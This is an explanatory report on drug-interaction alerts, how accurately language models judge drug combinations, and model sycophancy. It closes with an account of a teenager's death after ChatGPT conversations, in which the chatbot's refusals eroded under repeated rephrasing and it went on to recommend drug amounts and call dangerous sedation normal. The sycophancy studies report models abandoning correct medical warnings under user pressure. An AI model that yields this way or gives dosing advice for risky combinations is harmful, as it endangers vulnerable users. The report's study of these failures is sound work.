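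Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from baseline, after allowing for other causes such as workload. Nobody has validated this measure yet. It would take much more work than counting clicks, since someone has to judge whether each response is appropriate and keep doing so over time.

### From changed orders to prevented harm

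An alert can change what a doctor prescribes without making any difference to the patient. In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) searched more than three decades of research for studies that compared care with and without interaction alerts. They found only eight, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total.

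The alerts changed prescribing, roughly doubling the odds of the desired decision (pooled odds ratio 2.08). If 10% of doctors would make that decision without an alert, about 19% would make it with one. The confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 4.27, so the true effect could be close to nothing or very large.

The alerts did not significantly reduce the harms they targeted. The odds ratio was 0.86, and its confidence interval, 0.56 to 1.34, includes both a substantial reduction and a moderate increase. Mortality was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one study, patients with alerts left hospital three hours sooner, which Holbrook and colleagues call "possibly irrelevant".

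Prescribing can improve without any visible effect on patients. Doctors may cancel combinations that would have done no harm, or replace a drug with another that carries its own risk. A pharmacist or a routine blood test may catch the dangerous cases in both trial groups. The trials may also be too small to show a benefit. If 1% of patients suffered harm from an interaction and alerts prevented a quarter of it, a trial would need about 22,000 patients in each group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total is about the same as the number of patients in all eight studies combined. Five of the trials randomised groups instead of individual patients, which raises the required number further.

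In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues measured harm at five Australian hospitals that were moving to electronic records. Two switched on interaction alerts and three did not. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from the six months before the change and the six months after it. They identified 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (0.5%) harmed a patient. The alerts did not significantly change the number of clinically relevant interactions or the number of harms.

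Other details of the project help to explain why. In the three hospitals without alerts, the pharmacists judged only 27% of the potential interactions clinically relevant to the patient. They most often dismissed an interaction because of the dose, and most often took one seriously because the patient was also taking other drugs with the same effect, as in the triple whammy. An alert that only matches two drug names doesn't include the dose or the patient's other drugs.

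*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) is more favourable. Of the 69 studies it reviewed, 58 (84%) reported better prescribing. However, it covers every type of prescribing alert, including warnings about allergies and excessive doses. Only ten studies let the reviewers isolate the effect of interaction alerts, and five of those found an improvement. The review also counts studies without pooling their results. More than half of the studies compared periods before and after the alerts were introduced, so other changes over that time could have contributed to the results. Of the 13 randomised trials, 8 were positive. Eleven of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage.

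The two reviews disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Alerts in general often improve prescribing, but interaction alerts do so less reliably, and there is little evidence that interaction alerts prevent harm to patients. *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases* (2026) describes similarly inconclusive results from two trials of related software, which helped clinicians review older patients' medicines. The hazard ratio for drug-related hospital admissions was 0.95 in one trial, and the odds ratio for unplanned admission or death was 0.88 in the other. Both results slightly favour the software, but neither is statistically significant.

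The evidence conflicts on alerts about drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. One study in the 69-study review found that the alerts reduced these disturbances. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2025), a large observational study, found no effect on the targeted harm (odds ratio 1.13, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.36). More patients died in hospital after the alert was introduced than before, but this is weak evidence that the alert caused harm, because the earlier period was much smaller (477 encounters against 14,951 for one of the drugs) and the patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

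Hospitals still keep their alerts on. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Baysari recalls that her team struggled to find hospitals willing to leave interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed that they worked. Liability is another reason to keep them on, since a death after a missing alert may lead to a lawsuit, while a needless alert takes a doctor only a few seconds. Malone (2023), the final report of an American project on better-targeted alerts, lists the perceived risk of being sued among the reasons these systems have been slow to improve.

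### Remedies that researchers have tested

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, one of the 13 in the 69-study review, limited interaction alerts to combinations that pose a high risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the rate at which staff gave high-risk combinations fell by 12% after statistical adjustment (confidence interval 5% to 18%). According to the review, patients also spent less time in intensive care. The trial is the best evidence that a short list of alerts can outperform a broad one, but four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so it partly compares a short list with no list.

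A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals tested an alert that was hard to override, a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing warfarin and Bactrim together. Penn Medicine reports that doctors responded as intended to 57.2% of the alerts, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in the control group. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients who needed one of the two drugs had waited too long for it, though none of them came to harm. The block delayed necessary treatment even though the interaction is among the better-known dangerous ones and the users were hospital doctors.

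*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital that sorted its alerts into three severity levels. The alerts covered all kinds of prescribing problem, not just interactions. The system stopped the prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1% of reminders. Of the 52,146 reminders that doctors had to get through, 517 changed a prescription. The levels also contained different kinds of problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Hussain and colleagues compared alert designs across studies and saw no clear gain in acceptance from tiers alone.

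In the 69-study review, alerts that combined a drug with a laboratory test result improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies, compared with 5 of 10 for interaction alerts. An alert that appears only when a patient's kidneys are failing is more likely to be relevant than one that appears for everybody. The two groups of studies covered different drugs and patients, so the contrast is suggestive at most, but it fits how the Australian pharmacists used kidney function and other facts about the patient to decide which interactions mattered.

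Hussain and colleagues found that doctors changed the prescription after 38.7% of the pop-ups that interrupted them, but after 61.6% of the advice that arrived in other ways. In four of the seven alternatives, the alert went to a pharmacist, who could then discuss it with the doctor. Pharmacists probably screen out irrelevant alerts, and people tend to take advice better from a polite colleague than from an on-screen alert. However, there were only seven studies, and some of the pharmacist schemes covered antibiotics or kidney dosing, where the advice may be easier to accept anyway.

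### What carries over to a chat assistant

Somebody who asks an assistant whether two drugs are safe together wants the answer. The reply doesn't interrupt other work, and unless the person asks often, they haven't seen enough false alarms to start ignoring it. There is therefore much less reason to expect alert fatigue in chat. Direct evidence is scarce, since only one of the 22 studies in Hussain and colleagues' comparison of designs relied on prescribers to start the check themselves. Fatigue could also return if software ran a check whenever a message mentioned a medicine, so an operator still has to choose a sensible threshold.

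The bigger difference is that doctors filter the database's alerts, however imperfectly, by overriding four in five, while chat users with no medical training have little basis for telling false alerts from true ones. In the illustrative example, a good doctor discards most of the 196 false alerts before they affect anyone, but a chat user receives all 196 along with the 18 that matter. If dangerous combinations are rarer among the questions people type into a chatbot, say 5 in 1,000, the same checker produces about 199 false warnings for every 4 or 5 true ones. Nobody knows the real rate. People may ask mostly as a routine precaution, or mostly when they already have a reason to worry.

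A false warning can cause serious harm at home. The obvious way to obey a warning about two drugs is to stop taking one of them, and that one may be the anticoagulant that prevents a stroke. Researchers in the Philadelphia trial were watching for such consequences and found them within months, but no trial monitor is watching a chat user who stops taking warfarin.

Some of the doctors' reasons for overriding alerts also apply to lay users. A user may have taken the same two tablets every day for three years, for example, and a well-designed assistant would ask about this. But that history offers only limited reassurance if the danger is an occasional serious bleed, and lay users mostly can't rely on the most common professional reason, "will monitor". The hospital data on vitamin K antagonists are therefore a limited guide to the risk for chat users, because an interaction that causes no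 measurable harm on a ward, where staff test patients' blood, may be more dangerous at home.

Operators of chat assistants also lack the feedback that hospitals have. Hospital software logs each override, and a researcher can open the patient's chart to see what happened next. If doctors dismiss a rule 99% of the time and reviewers agree with them, the hospital can delete the rule. A chat operator typically sees only the conversation, so it can't tell whether the user took the tablets or came to harm. A bad rule could therefore frighten people for years without anyone noticing.

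The disappointing trials measured what alerts add to care that already includes doctors, pharmacists and blood tests, so a checker could still be useful in chat. Someone asking a chat assistant at home may have none of these safeguards. A warning could then prevent more harm, but there would also be nobody to correct a wrong one. None of the trials described here gave interaction warnings directly to the public, so the size of either effect is unknown.

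Baysari argues in the Australian Pharmacist interview that a hospital that keeps adding alerts shifts the responsibility for judging them onto clinicians, who then take the blame when something goes wrong. The problem would be worse in chat, because an assistant that passed on every database entry would shift that responsibility onto someone with far less knowledge. The pharmacist schemes suggest that the assistant could instead receive the alert, ask about the patient's circumstances and explain only what is relevant. A forced lookup would allow this, but a hard gate mostly would not. The gate's rules would therefore have to be good enough to apply without a professional's judgment, and few hospital alerts today meet that standard.

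## How accurate and consistent are language models on drug combinations?

The case for a checker depends partly on how well an assistant does without one. An assistant that answers from memory can miss a dangerous combination, warn about a harmless one, overstate the risk of a minor interaction, or give different answers to the same question.

Current models answer most pharmacy test questions correctly. *DrugRAG* (2025) tested three models released in the second half of 2025 without giving them any outside source. GPT-5 answered 92% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.5 87% and Gemini 3 Pro 75%. But a test question usually specifies what to look for, unlike a list of medicines that a user types in.

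### Missed dangers

Models rarely miss an interaction when asked about it directly. In October 2025, Lee, Simon and colleagues tested the free version of GPT-5 on 40 invented cases of patients about to have surgery (*ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, 2026). Each prompt named the patient's medicines and the anaesthetic drugs, and asked whether any of them interacted. Judged against Lexicomp, the model gave a complete answer in 39 cases on the first run and 37 on the second. The paper reports this as 76 of 80 interactions, a sensitivity of 95%, although the 80 appear to be responses (40 cases, two runs) and not separate interactions. In all four incomplete answers, the model still identified at least one major interaction. In one it left out only some advice on managing the combination, and in another it didn't mention that fluoxetine affects how the body breaks down methadone.

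Every case contained a known interaction, so a model that warned about everything could have scored just as well. Older tests had the same weakness. In *The Capability of ChatGPT in Predicting and Explaining Common Drug-Drug Interactions*, Juhi, Pipil and colleagues (2023) tested an early ChatGPT on 40 known interactions, and it identified 39. But Lee and colleagues also cite a study that tested ChatGPT-3.5 on hospital patients' records and found a sensitivity between 6% and 16%. Results evidently depend heavily on the format of the test, and a near-perfect score on known pairs is weak evidence of how well a model would handle a long medication list.

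Real medication lists are still harder for newer models. In September 2025, Ceylan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the lists of 101 intensive-care patients, who took a median of eight drugs, and asked only for major (D) and contraindicated (X) interactions. GPT-5 identified 80 interactions that UpToDate, the study's reference, rated D or X, but missed 25 that UpToDate rated D. Its sensitivity was therefore at best 80 out of 105, or 76%.

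A model may also overlook an interaction because nobody has asked about one. Someone might mention warfarin early in a conversation and later ask what to take for a headache. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar situation with 2,443 simulated consultations, which a language model wrote and GPT-4 screened for realism. Of these, 1,380 involved a possible interaction and 1,063 involved a contraindication, meaning a condition that makes a drug unsafe for the patient. The model being tested read each dialogue and chose one of three drugs: one unrelated to the symptoms, one that treated them but was unsafe for this patient, and one that treated them safely.

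On the interaction cases, GPT-4 chose the safe drug 30% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the eight models at 38%, and the worst scored 22%. Random guessing would give 33%, so seven of the eight did worse than chance. Such low scores suggest that the models favored the unsafe drug, presumably because it fitted the symptoms. They did better on contraindications, scoring 34% to 59%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models struggle most when a dialogue implies a risk without stating it. That is plausible, but they infer it from the lower interaction scores and did not compare stated risks with implied ones. Their answer key also counts a drug as safe if their database lists no conflict, so a gap in the database could lead it to mark a dangerous drug as correct. All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier.

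Some evidence suggests that later models still overlook such risks. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) tested six models on points that models had previously got wrong in simulated consultations. All six, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, failed to manage the interaction between carbamazepine and contraception. Only Claude Opus 4.5 identified the interaction between the antidepressants bupropion and sertraline. The items were chosen to be hard, so the results don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. *RxEval* (2026), which asked models to recommend medicines for patients, includes cases in which GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked information stated outright in the patient record.

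Smaller models are a bigger worry because an operator might choose one to save money. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a set of patient-based tests, found that Qwen models largely failed to identify medication hazards unless they had extra training, while MedGemma, a model with medical training, did better. Models may miss dangers partly because texts about a drug mention the diseases it treats more often than the patients it could harm. *LABEL* (2026) compares the two kinds of coverage drug by drug and tests models' recall of each.

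### Invented and inflated warnings

GPT-5's larger problem in intensive care was excessive warnings. It raised 726 alerts for the 101 patients, about seven each, while UpToDate listed only about one serious interaction per patient. The prompt had asked for serious interactions only, so the model rated all 726 as D or X. UpToDate rated the same combinations very differently:

| UpToDate's rating | Alerts from GPT-5 | Share of alerts |
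|---|---|---|
| D or X (change therapy or avoid) | 80 | 11% |
| C (monitor) | 262 | 36% |
| B (no action needed) | 35 | 5% |
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |

The 297 alerts for combinations rated B or C are inflated, at least by UpToDate's standard. The model may have invented some of the other 349, but others probably describe real effects. Ceylan and colleagues did not count deliberate combinations, such as two or three blood pressure drugs, as interactions. GPT-5 was not told to exclude these, so it could have flagged them. It also had no information about doses, kidney function or other illnesses, and might have given fewer warnings with those details.

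GPT-5's 11% positive predictive value is low partly because serious interactions are rare. The average and spread of the patients' drug counts imply roughly 3,300 possible pairs in total. If each alert concerned one pair, GPT-5 left about 80% of the non-serious pairs unflagged, the same specificity as the illustrative checker in the discussion of hospital alerts, where only 8% of alerts mattered. But an operator can set a checker to display only D and X ratings, which would have cut the alerts here to about one per patient. GPT-5 had received an equivalent instruction and still produced seven per patient.

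The paper's headline statistics measure only whether GPT-5 chose the same letter as UpToDate for the 84 patients for whom UpToDate listed a D or X interaction. The paper also appears to have swapped sensitivity with positive predictive value, and specificity with negative predictive value. UpToDate classed 54 of these patients as D, and GPT-5 also classed 44 of them as D. With D as the positive class, sensitivity is therefore 44 ÷ 54 = 81.5%, but the paper gives 69.8%. GPT-5 classed 63 patients as D in total, so the positive predictive value is 44 ÷ 63 = 69.8%, but the paper gives 81.5%.

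The analysis also leaves out the 17 patients for whom UpToDate listed no serious interaction. GPT-5 raised at least one serious alert for each of them, so its specificity by patient was zero. The paper's median of 0 UpToDate interactions per patient is also inconsistent with its report that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious one, since a median of 0 would mean that at least half had none. The alert counts are probably more reliable, since 726 alerts for 101 patients matches the reported average of 7.2.

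*Comparing Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek) and Oral Surgeons* (Tayeb, Barausse and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in several models in a larger test, using 500 simulated patients having a wisdom tooth removed. Each patient took regular medicines as well as a painkiller, an antibiotic and a corticosteroid for the operation. Between July and October 2025, five models each gave every case a single rating on the Lexicomp scale. Three experienced surgeons agreed on the reference ratings. A rating of D or X meant that someone had to act.

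| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Same rating as the surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 42% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 57% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 56% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88% | 55% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 18% | 100% | 50.6% |

DeepSeek-Chat agreed with the surgeons most often and had the highest overall accuracy on whether to act, 91.8%. But it was also the most dangerous model, because it missed 82% of the cases that required action. Only about 50 of the 500 cases required action, so a program that always answered "no action" would have scored about 90%.

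The other four models caught nearly all the dangerous cases but raised false alarms in 43% to 58% of the rest. At most one in five of their warnings was right. Most of these errors were small, since at least 95% of each model's ratings were within one grade of the surgeons'. The surgeons gave hardly any case an A, so nearly all the "harmless" cases contained some recorded interaction. The typical mistake was therefore to recommend changing treatment when the surgeons would only have monitored the patient. The study provides little evidence on how often models report an interaction that doesn't exist.

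GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 98% and DeepSeek-Chat 18%, partly because they differed in caution. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model's ratings rank dangerous cases above the others, regardless of the threshold for action. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The models were much closer on this measure, with GPT-5 at 0.78 and DeepSeek-Chat at 0.70. Prompting for more caution could presumably mean fewer missed dangers but more false alarms, and prompting for less could do the reverse, but neither model separated dangerous cases from the others well.

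### The problem with scoring against one database

A study that scores a model against one database counts every error in the database as an error by the model. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drug pairs are truly dangerous. A database lists 40 of them, misses 10 and wrongly lists 40 harmless pairs. A perfect model would flag exactly the 50 dangerous pairs, but a researcher using the database as the reference would record the following:

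sensitivity = 40 ÷ 80 = 50%

positive predictive value = 40 ÷ 50 = 80%

Suppose a test uses an interaction database as its answer key. The database flags 80 drug pairs as dangerous, but 40 of them are harmless, and it omits 10 pairs that are dangerous. A model that classified every pair correctly would appear to miss half the dangerous pairs and raise 10 false alarms. A model that had memorised the database would score 100% both for detecting dangerous pairs and for avoiding false alarms. This kind of test therefore can't detect errors that a model has learned from the same sources as the database's editors.

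The problem is real because few drug pairs appear in all the major databases. Some of the 349 alerts without an UpToDate entry might match one in another database, and GPT-5's ratings would probably look less inflated if compared with Micromedex's. Ceylan and colleagues suggest that future studies use a panel of experts or a consensus of several databases.

The panel of surgeons in the dental study could consult Lexicomp, Micromedex and a standard textbook, and they adopted the most serious rating when these sources disagreed. This rule should have favoured models that warn readily, because it made a warning the correct answer in borderline cases. Four of the five models still over-warned. The intensive-care study used a different reference, UpToDate, so gaps in UpToDate are unlikely to be the only reason models over-warn.

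Medical records can't easily replace expert judgment. Normand and colleagues considered using codes in NHS records to identify patients with a medication problem. But doctors had changed the patient's medicines within three months of 30.8% of reviews whose codes indicated a problem and 30.2% of reviews whose codes indicated none. The codes evidently couldn't show which patients had a problem, so the researchers asked an experienced clinician to judge each case.

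### Finding a problem and getting the advice right

The clinician judged the model's output fully correct for only 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had no outside drug reference. Its sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 83.1%, described earlier, measure only whether it flagged the right patients. Among the 206 patients who had problems, it identified every problem correctly in only 121, and proposed an appropriate response in only 71 of those. The other 59 fully correct outputs were for patients it rightly did not flag.

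The model failed to handle context about six times for every factual error it made. It often mistook two strengths of the same tablet for an accidental duplicate, when the doctor had prescribed both to make up the intended dose. It recommended restarting four heart medicines for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier, although treatment at that stage usually puts comfort first. For four patients, it advised immediately stopping a medicine that needs to be stopped gradually. An interaction checker wouldn't correct any of these mistakes.

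A clinician estimated that most of the model's failures would have caused no harm (48.3%) or mild harm (43.5%) if someone had followed the advice without checking it. Another 7.5% would have caused moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm, because the model recommended stopping a heart drug immediately without establishing why the patient took it. Chat users might fare worse, because they are more likely to follow advice without checking it, or better, because they usually ask simpler questions. The model did worse on complicated patients. Its average score from the clinician's assessments, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 for people on four medicines or fewer to 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

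Extra reasoning and medical training helped less than might be expected. Normand and colleagues used an automated score and found that gpt-oss-120b did slightly worse at its highest reasoning setting than at medium (0.435 against 0.459), because it raised more false alarms. MedGemma beat the general model it was built from, but scored only 0.239. These are all open models from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

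### Ten answers for the same patient

Comparing a model's answers with one another tests consistency without a reference standard. In the anaesthesia study, the model received identical prompts twice on the same day and scored 39 and then 37 out of 40. In the second run, it correctly answered the one case it had missed in the first, but got three others wrong. Four of the 40 verdicts therefore changed within a day, so the description "largely consistent" in the paper somewhat understates the variation.

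Normand and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b ten times on each patient and scored every output from 0 to 1 against the clinician's feedback. The scores for a patient's best and worst outputs differed by 0.55 on average. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) had highly consistent reviews, defined as a standard deviation below 0.1. Another language model scored the outputs, but its scoring varied about a fifth as much, so it can't explain most of the spread.

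The basic decision to flag a patient was more stable, but only when the model flagged the patient the first time. It flagged those patients again in 96.4% of later runs, whereas when it first found nothing wrong, it found nothing again in only 62.9%. Someone told that a combination is fine might well receive a warning if they asked again.

The repeated runs also cast doubt on the model's perfect sensitivity. At these rates, a typical run should flag about 199 of the 206 patients with a problem, not all 206, and leave about 45 of the other 71 unflagged, not 59. That implies an accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 95.7% based on the clinician's judgments. The researchers attribute this 7.9-point gap to anchoring, meaning that the clinician had already seen the model's answers and was influenced by them.

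Older systems were less consistent. According to Ceylan and colleagues, a study of an unspecified ChatGPT version found inconsistencies in 90% of repeated prompts about interactions. Evidence on 2026 models comes mostly from other subjects. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked models 270 questions about computer security ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%. These rates are reassuring, but the threshold was lenient. The ten answers only had to be more likely to support one another than not, so individual answers could still contradict each other, as two from Claude 4.7 did about what a secure web connection guarantees.

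Language models' graded judgments seem to vary more than their yes-or-no judgments, which matters because severity ratings are graded. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, GPT-5-mini rated the quality of research papers five times. All five ratings were identical in 62% of cases and were at least in the same direction in 90%. If drug ratings behave similarly, a model may reliably flag ibuprofen with warfarin as a problem but alternate between "monitor" and "avoid".

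Language models are sometimes inconsistent about whether they answer at all. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* put each patient question to Google's Gemini three times, and Gemini occasionally refused to answer one, two or all three times.

A consistent model can still be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small older model, on 200 medical exam questions, each worded five ways. On 77 of them, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. An operator who checked for errors by asking several times and comparing the answers would have missed all 77.

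### Wording, order and brand names

People describe the same drug combination in many ways, so changes in wording matter more in practice than repeated runs of one prompt. *All Models are Wrong, Some are Annotated* used GPT-5.2 to label biomedical files and found that 4.6% of labels changed between identical runs, compared with 8% to 9% between different prompts. *Evaluation of the Accuracy and Reliability of Responses Generated by Artificial Intelligence* found no significant difference between prompting techniques on clinical pharmacology questions, but it compared the average quality of the answers, which can stay level while individual answers change.

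The order in which two drugs are listed can also affect a model's answer. In *MARD*, Riyazat, Lelo and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the mechanism of an interaction and which drug acts on which. When the researchers swapped the two drugs, a model trained only to imitate larger ones changed its answer in 51.4% of cases. The task tested whether models could explain interactions rather than detect them, and the prompts supplied structured facts about each drug. Even with those facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.49 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare mechanisms count as much as common ones. A fluent explanation of why two drugs interact is therefore weak evidence that the model has identified the right reason.

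Brand names cause a different kind of error. Part of a generic name often reveals the type of drug, such as "-pril" in captopril or "-statin" in simvastatin. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies how language models use these word parts as shortcuts. Brand names usually lack such clues or contain misleading ones. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) found that models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese medicines when identifying their ingredients.

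Besides the opioid mix-up over Monomil XL in the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b implied in one case that the tablet contained clopidogrel, which prevents clots, and in another that it was a calcium channel blocker, a different type of heart drug. A model that mistakes the tablet for clopidogrel will warn about bleeding with ibuprofen when there is no such danger, and may overlook the tablet's real interactions. It can make these errors even if it can correctly list every interaction of both drugs.

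Few controlled studies compare how the newest models handle brand and generic names. *TxAgent* (2025) replaced the drug names in a set of questions with brand names, generic names or descriptions. People who forget what their tablets are called can often only describe them, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, identified the right drug from its description only 55.8% of the time.

### Pressure from the user

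Someone who wants to take two drugs together may argue with a warning. Because models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, the user can talk the model out of the warning without meaning to. If the user says "My doctor said it's fine," that may be true, and the assistant should then take it into account, but the user may also be half-remembering a remark about a different painkiller.

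*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested 20 model configurations on ten patient records with five levels of pressure. At the highest level, the user claimed that a named doctor had confirmed a statement about the record. Smaller models generally gave in more often as the pressure rose. Larger models gave in much less often, but even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, both from 2026, occasionally did.

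Timing matters as well as persistence. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research in which a fabricated source made models more likely to accept a false medical claim if the source came with the question, but less likely if it came after the model had answered. A user who begins with "I read that these two are safe together" may therefore influence the model more than one who objects later.

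A model's average rate of giving in to users doesn't reliably predict whether it will give in on a particular question. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), the odds of giving in during a long exchange were about 16 times higher for an especially vulnerable medical question than for an average one, while an especially sycophantic model raised the odds 5.6 times. A model could therefore pass a general test of sycophancy and still give in on a particular pair of drugs. Putting the verified answer in the models' instructions made them give in less often, which supports looking up the combination before the model replies. Even with that answer, models still gave in 13.7% of the time in one category of questions.

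## What about alcohol, supplements and recreational drugs?

The tests above mostly concerned prescribed medicines. People also drink alcohol, take herbal products and use illegal drugs, and some would rather ask a chat assistant about these than a doctor who might disapprove. Interaction checkers are weakest for these substances because their editors rely on evidence from manufacturers and researchers, most of it about approved medicines.

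### What clinical databases record

Alcohol is the best covered of these substances. The official labels of sedatives, opioid painkillers and many other medicines warn about it, and Micromedex, Lexicomp and the BNF all have records for it. Micromedex lists alcohol interactions separately from drug-drug interactions, though, so an operator who connected an assistant only to the drug-drug records could miss them. The records are also crude, since one entry often has to cover everything from a glass of wine to years of heavy drinking. With warfarin, a binge tends to slow the drug's breakdown, while long-term heavy drinking tends to speed it up.

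Unlike most herbs, St John's wort has been tested in volunteer trials, which showed that it speeds up the breakdown of many medicines, including contraceptive pills, so the main databases list it. The lack of such trials for most other herbs helps to explain why databases overlap so little on herbal products. Two bottles labelled with the same plant can also contain very different amounts of the active compounds, but a checker that receives only the plant's name treats them as identical.

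Kratom, the leaf of a Southeast Asian tree, is even harder to write interaction rules for. American shops sell it as powder, capsules and drinks, and its main compounds act on the same receptors as opioids. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved it as a medicine, so editors have no official prescribing information. They could reasonably extend the opioid rules to kratom because of how it acts, or wait for direct evidence. They also have to decide whether 7-OH, a much stronger related compound that companies sell separately, needs its own record.

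Cannabis falls somewhere in between. Purified cannabidiol, one of its compounds, is an approved epilepsy medicine, and the manufacturer had to study its interactions. Those results apply less well to a joint, which contains many other compounds in unknown amounts.

Researchers can rarely give volunteers an illegal drug alongside a second drug, so most of the evidence on these interactions comes from poisonings, where it is often unclear what the person took. A counterfeit tablet sold as Xanax may contain a different sedative or an opioid, so a checker's record for Xanax may not apply to it even if the record is correct.

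Some specialist services do better within a narrow field. The University of Liverpool's checker for HIV medicines includes recreational drugs because doctors needed to know how the two interact. It doesn't help someone who wants to know about combining two recreational drugs.

### Charts made by harm-reduction groups

Harm-reduction groups try to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. One of them, TripSit, is a volunteer organisation that offers online support to people who use drugs, and it publishes a widely shared chart of combinations. Its volunteers draw on published research where it exists, on pharmacology and on users' own reports. The chart is a grid with a colour for each pair:

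| TripSit category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Low risk & synergy | The effects strengthen each other, and careful users are unlikely to have a bad reaction |
| Low risk & no synergy | The effects don't add up, and a bad reaction is unlikely |
| Low risk & decrease | One drug weakens the other, and a bad reaction is unlikely |
| Caution | Physical harm is unusual, but the effects may be unpleasant or unpredictable |
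| Unsafe | There is a considerable risk of physical harm |
| Dangerous | The combination can kill, and people should always avoid it |

Clinicians use Lexicomp ratings to decide how to manage a patient's treatment. TripSit's categories are for people deciding what to take that night, without a prescriber or blood tests. A chat user's situation is arguably closer to theirs than to a clinician's. TripSit's chart also covers many drug pairs that clinical editors have little reason to review.

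It has weaknesses that matter for routing. Users' reports come from people who survived and chose to write about it, so they can make a rare but deadly reaction look milder than it is. The coloured squares don't show how strong the evidence is. Many rows cover whole classes, such as opioids, so someone has to decide whether kratom belongs there. No clinical database would use "synergy" as a category in this way. A clinician sees stronger effects as a risk, but someone looking for a stronger high could take the label as a recommendation, especially if an assistant repeated it in a friendly tone.

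The two traditions largely agree on the most dangerous sedative combinations. TripSit puts benzodiazepines with either alcohol or opioids in its highest danger category. The US label for Xanax, a brand of the benzodiazepine alprazolam, carries the FDA's most prominent type of warning about taking it with opioids, and its patient guide tells people not to drink alcohol without first talking to a healthcare provider.

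### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student, died at his family's home in San Jose, California, on 31 May 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, later found his ChatGPT conversations on his computer and gave 18 months of logs to SFGATE, which published *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* in January 2026. According to the article, the toxicology report attributed his death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably slowed his nervous system until he stopped breathing. His blood alcohol was about one and a half times the usual US driving limit. He may also have taken 7-OH, since he opened his last conversation with a question about it.

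In the first logged exchange, in November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom would produce a strong high and explained that he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT declined to discuss substance use and suggested a health professional. Nelson typed, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab. Over the following months, the safeguards weakened as he kept asking and rephrasing his questions. ChatGPT later recommended amounts, encouraged a heavier session with cough syrup and suggested music to go with it.

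Two weeks before Nelson's death, one of his friends used the account to ask for help because Nelson had taken a very large amount of Xanax. ChatGPT replied that this was a life-threatening emergency and urged the friend to get help. Questions from the account continued over the next ten hours, and the replies changed. SFGATE reports that Nelson, who seemed by then to have combined kratom with Xanax, asked whether the mixture could blur his vision and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers because he didn't want to worry. ChatGPT mentioned that his nervous system might be slowed, but called the feeling normal and probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

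Shortly after midnight on 31 May, Nelson told ChatGPT that he had taken kratom and asked whether a little Xanax could relieve the nausea. ChatGPT replied that the combination was dangerous and that he should take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants such as alcohol. It also described how Xanax could calm him, recommended an amount and offered more help if he still felt sick, possibly by adding Benadryl, a sedating antihistamine. His mother found him that afternoon.

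In January 2026, Turner-Scott told SFGATE that she didn't have the energy to sue. On 12 May, she and her husband, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) summarises the 57-page complaint. The couple's main allegation is that OpenAI removed protections when it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That April, ChatGPT had still refused to answer Nelson's questions about recreational drugs. The couple also claim that OpenAI wrote new instructions telling its models to "inform - not influence" on topics including drug use and to avoid sounding preachy.

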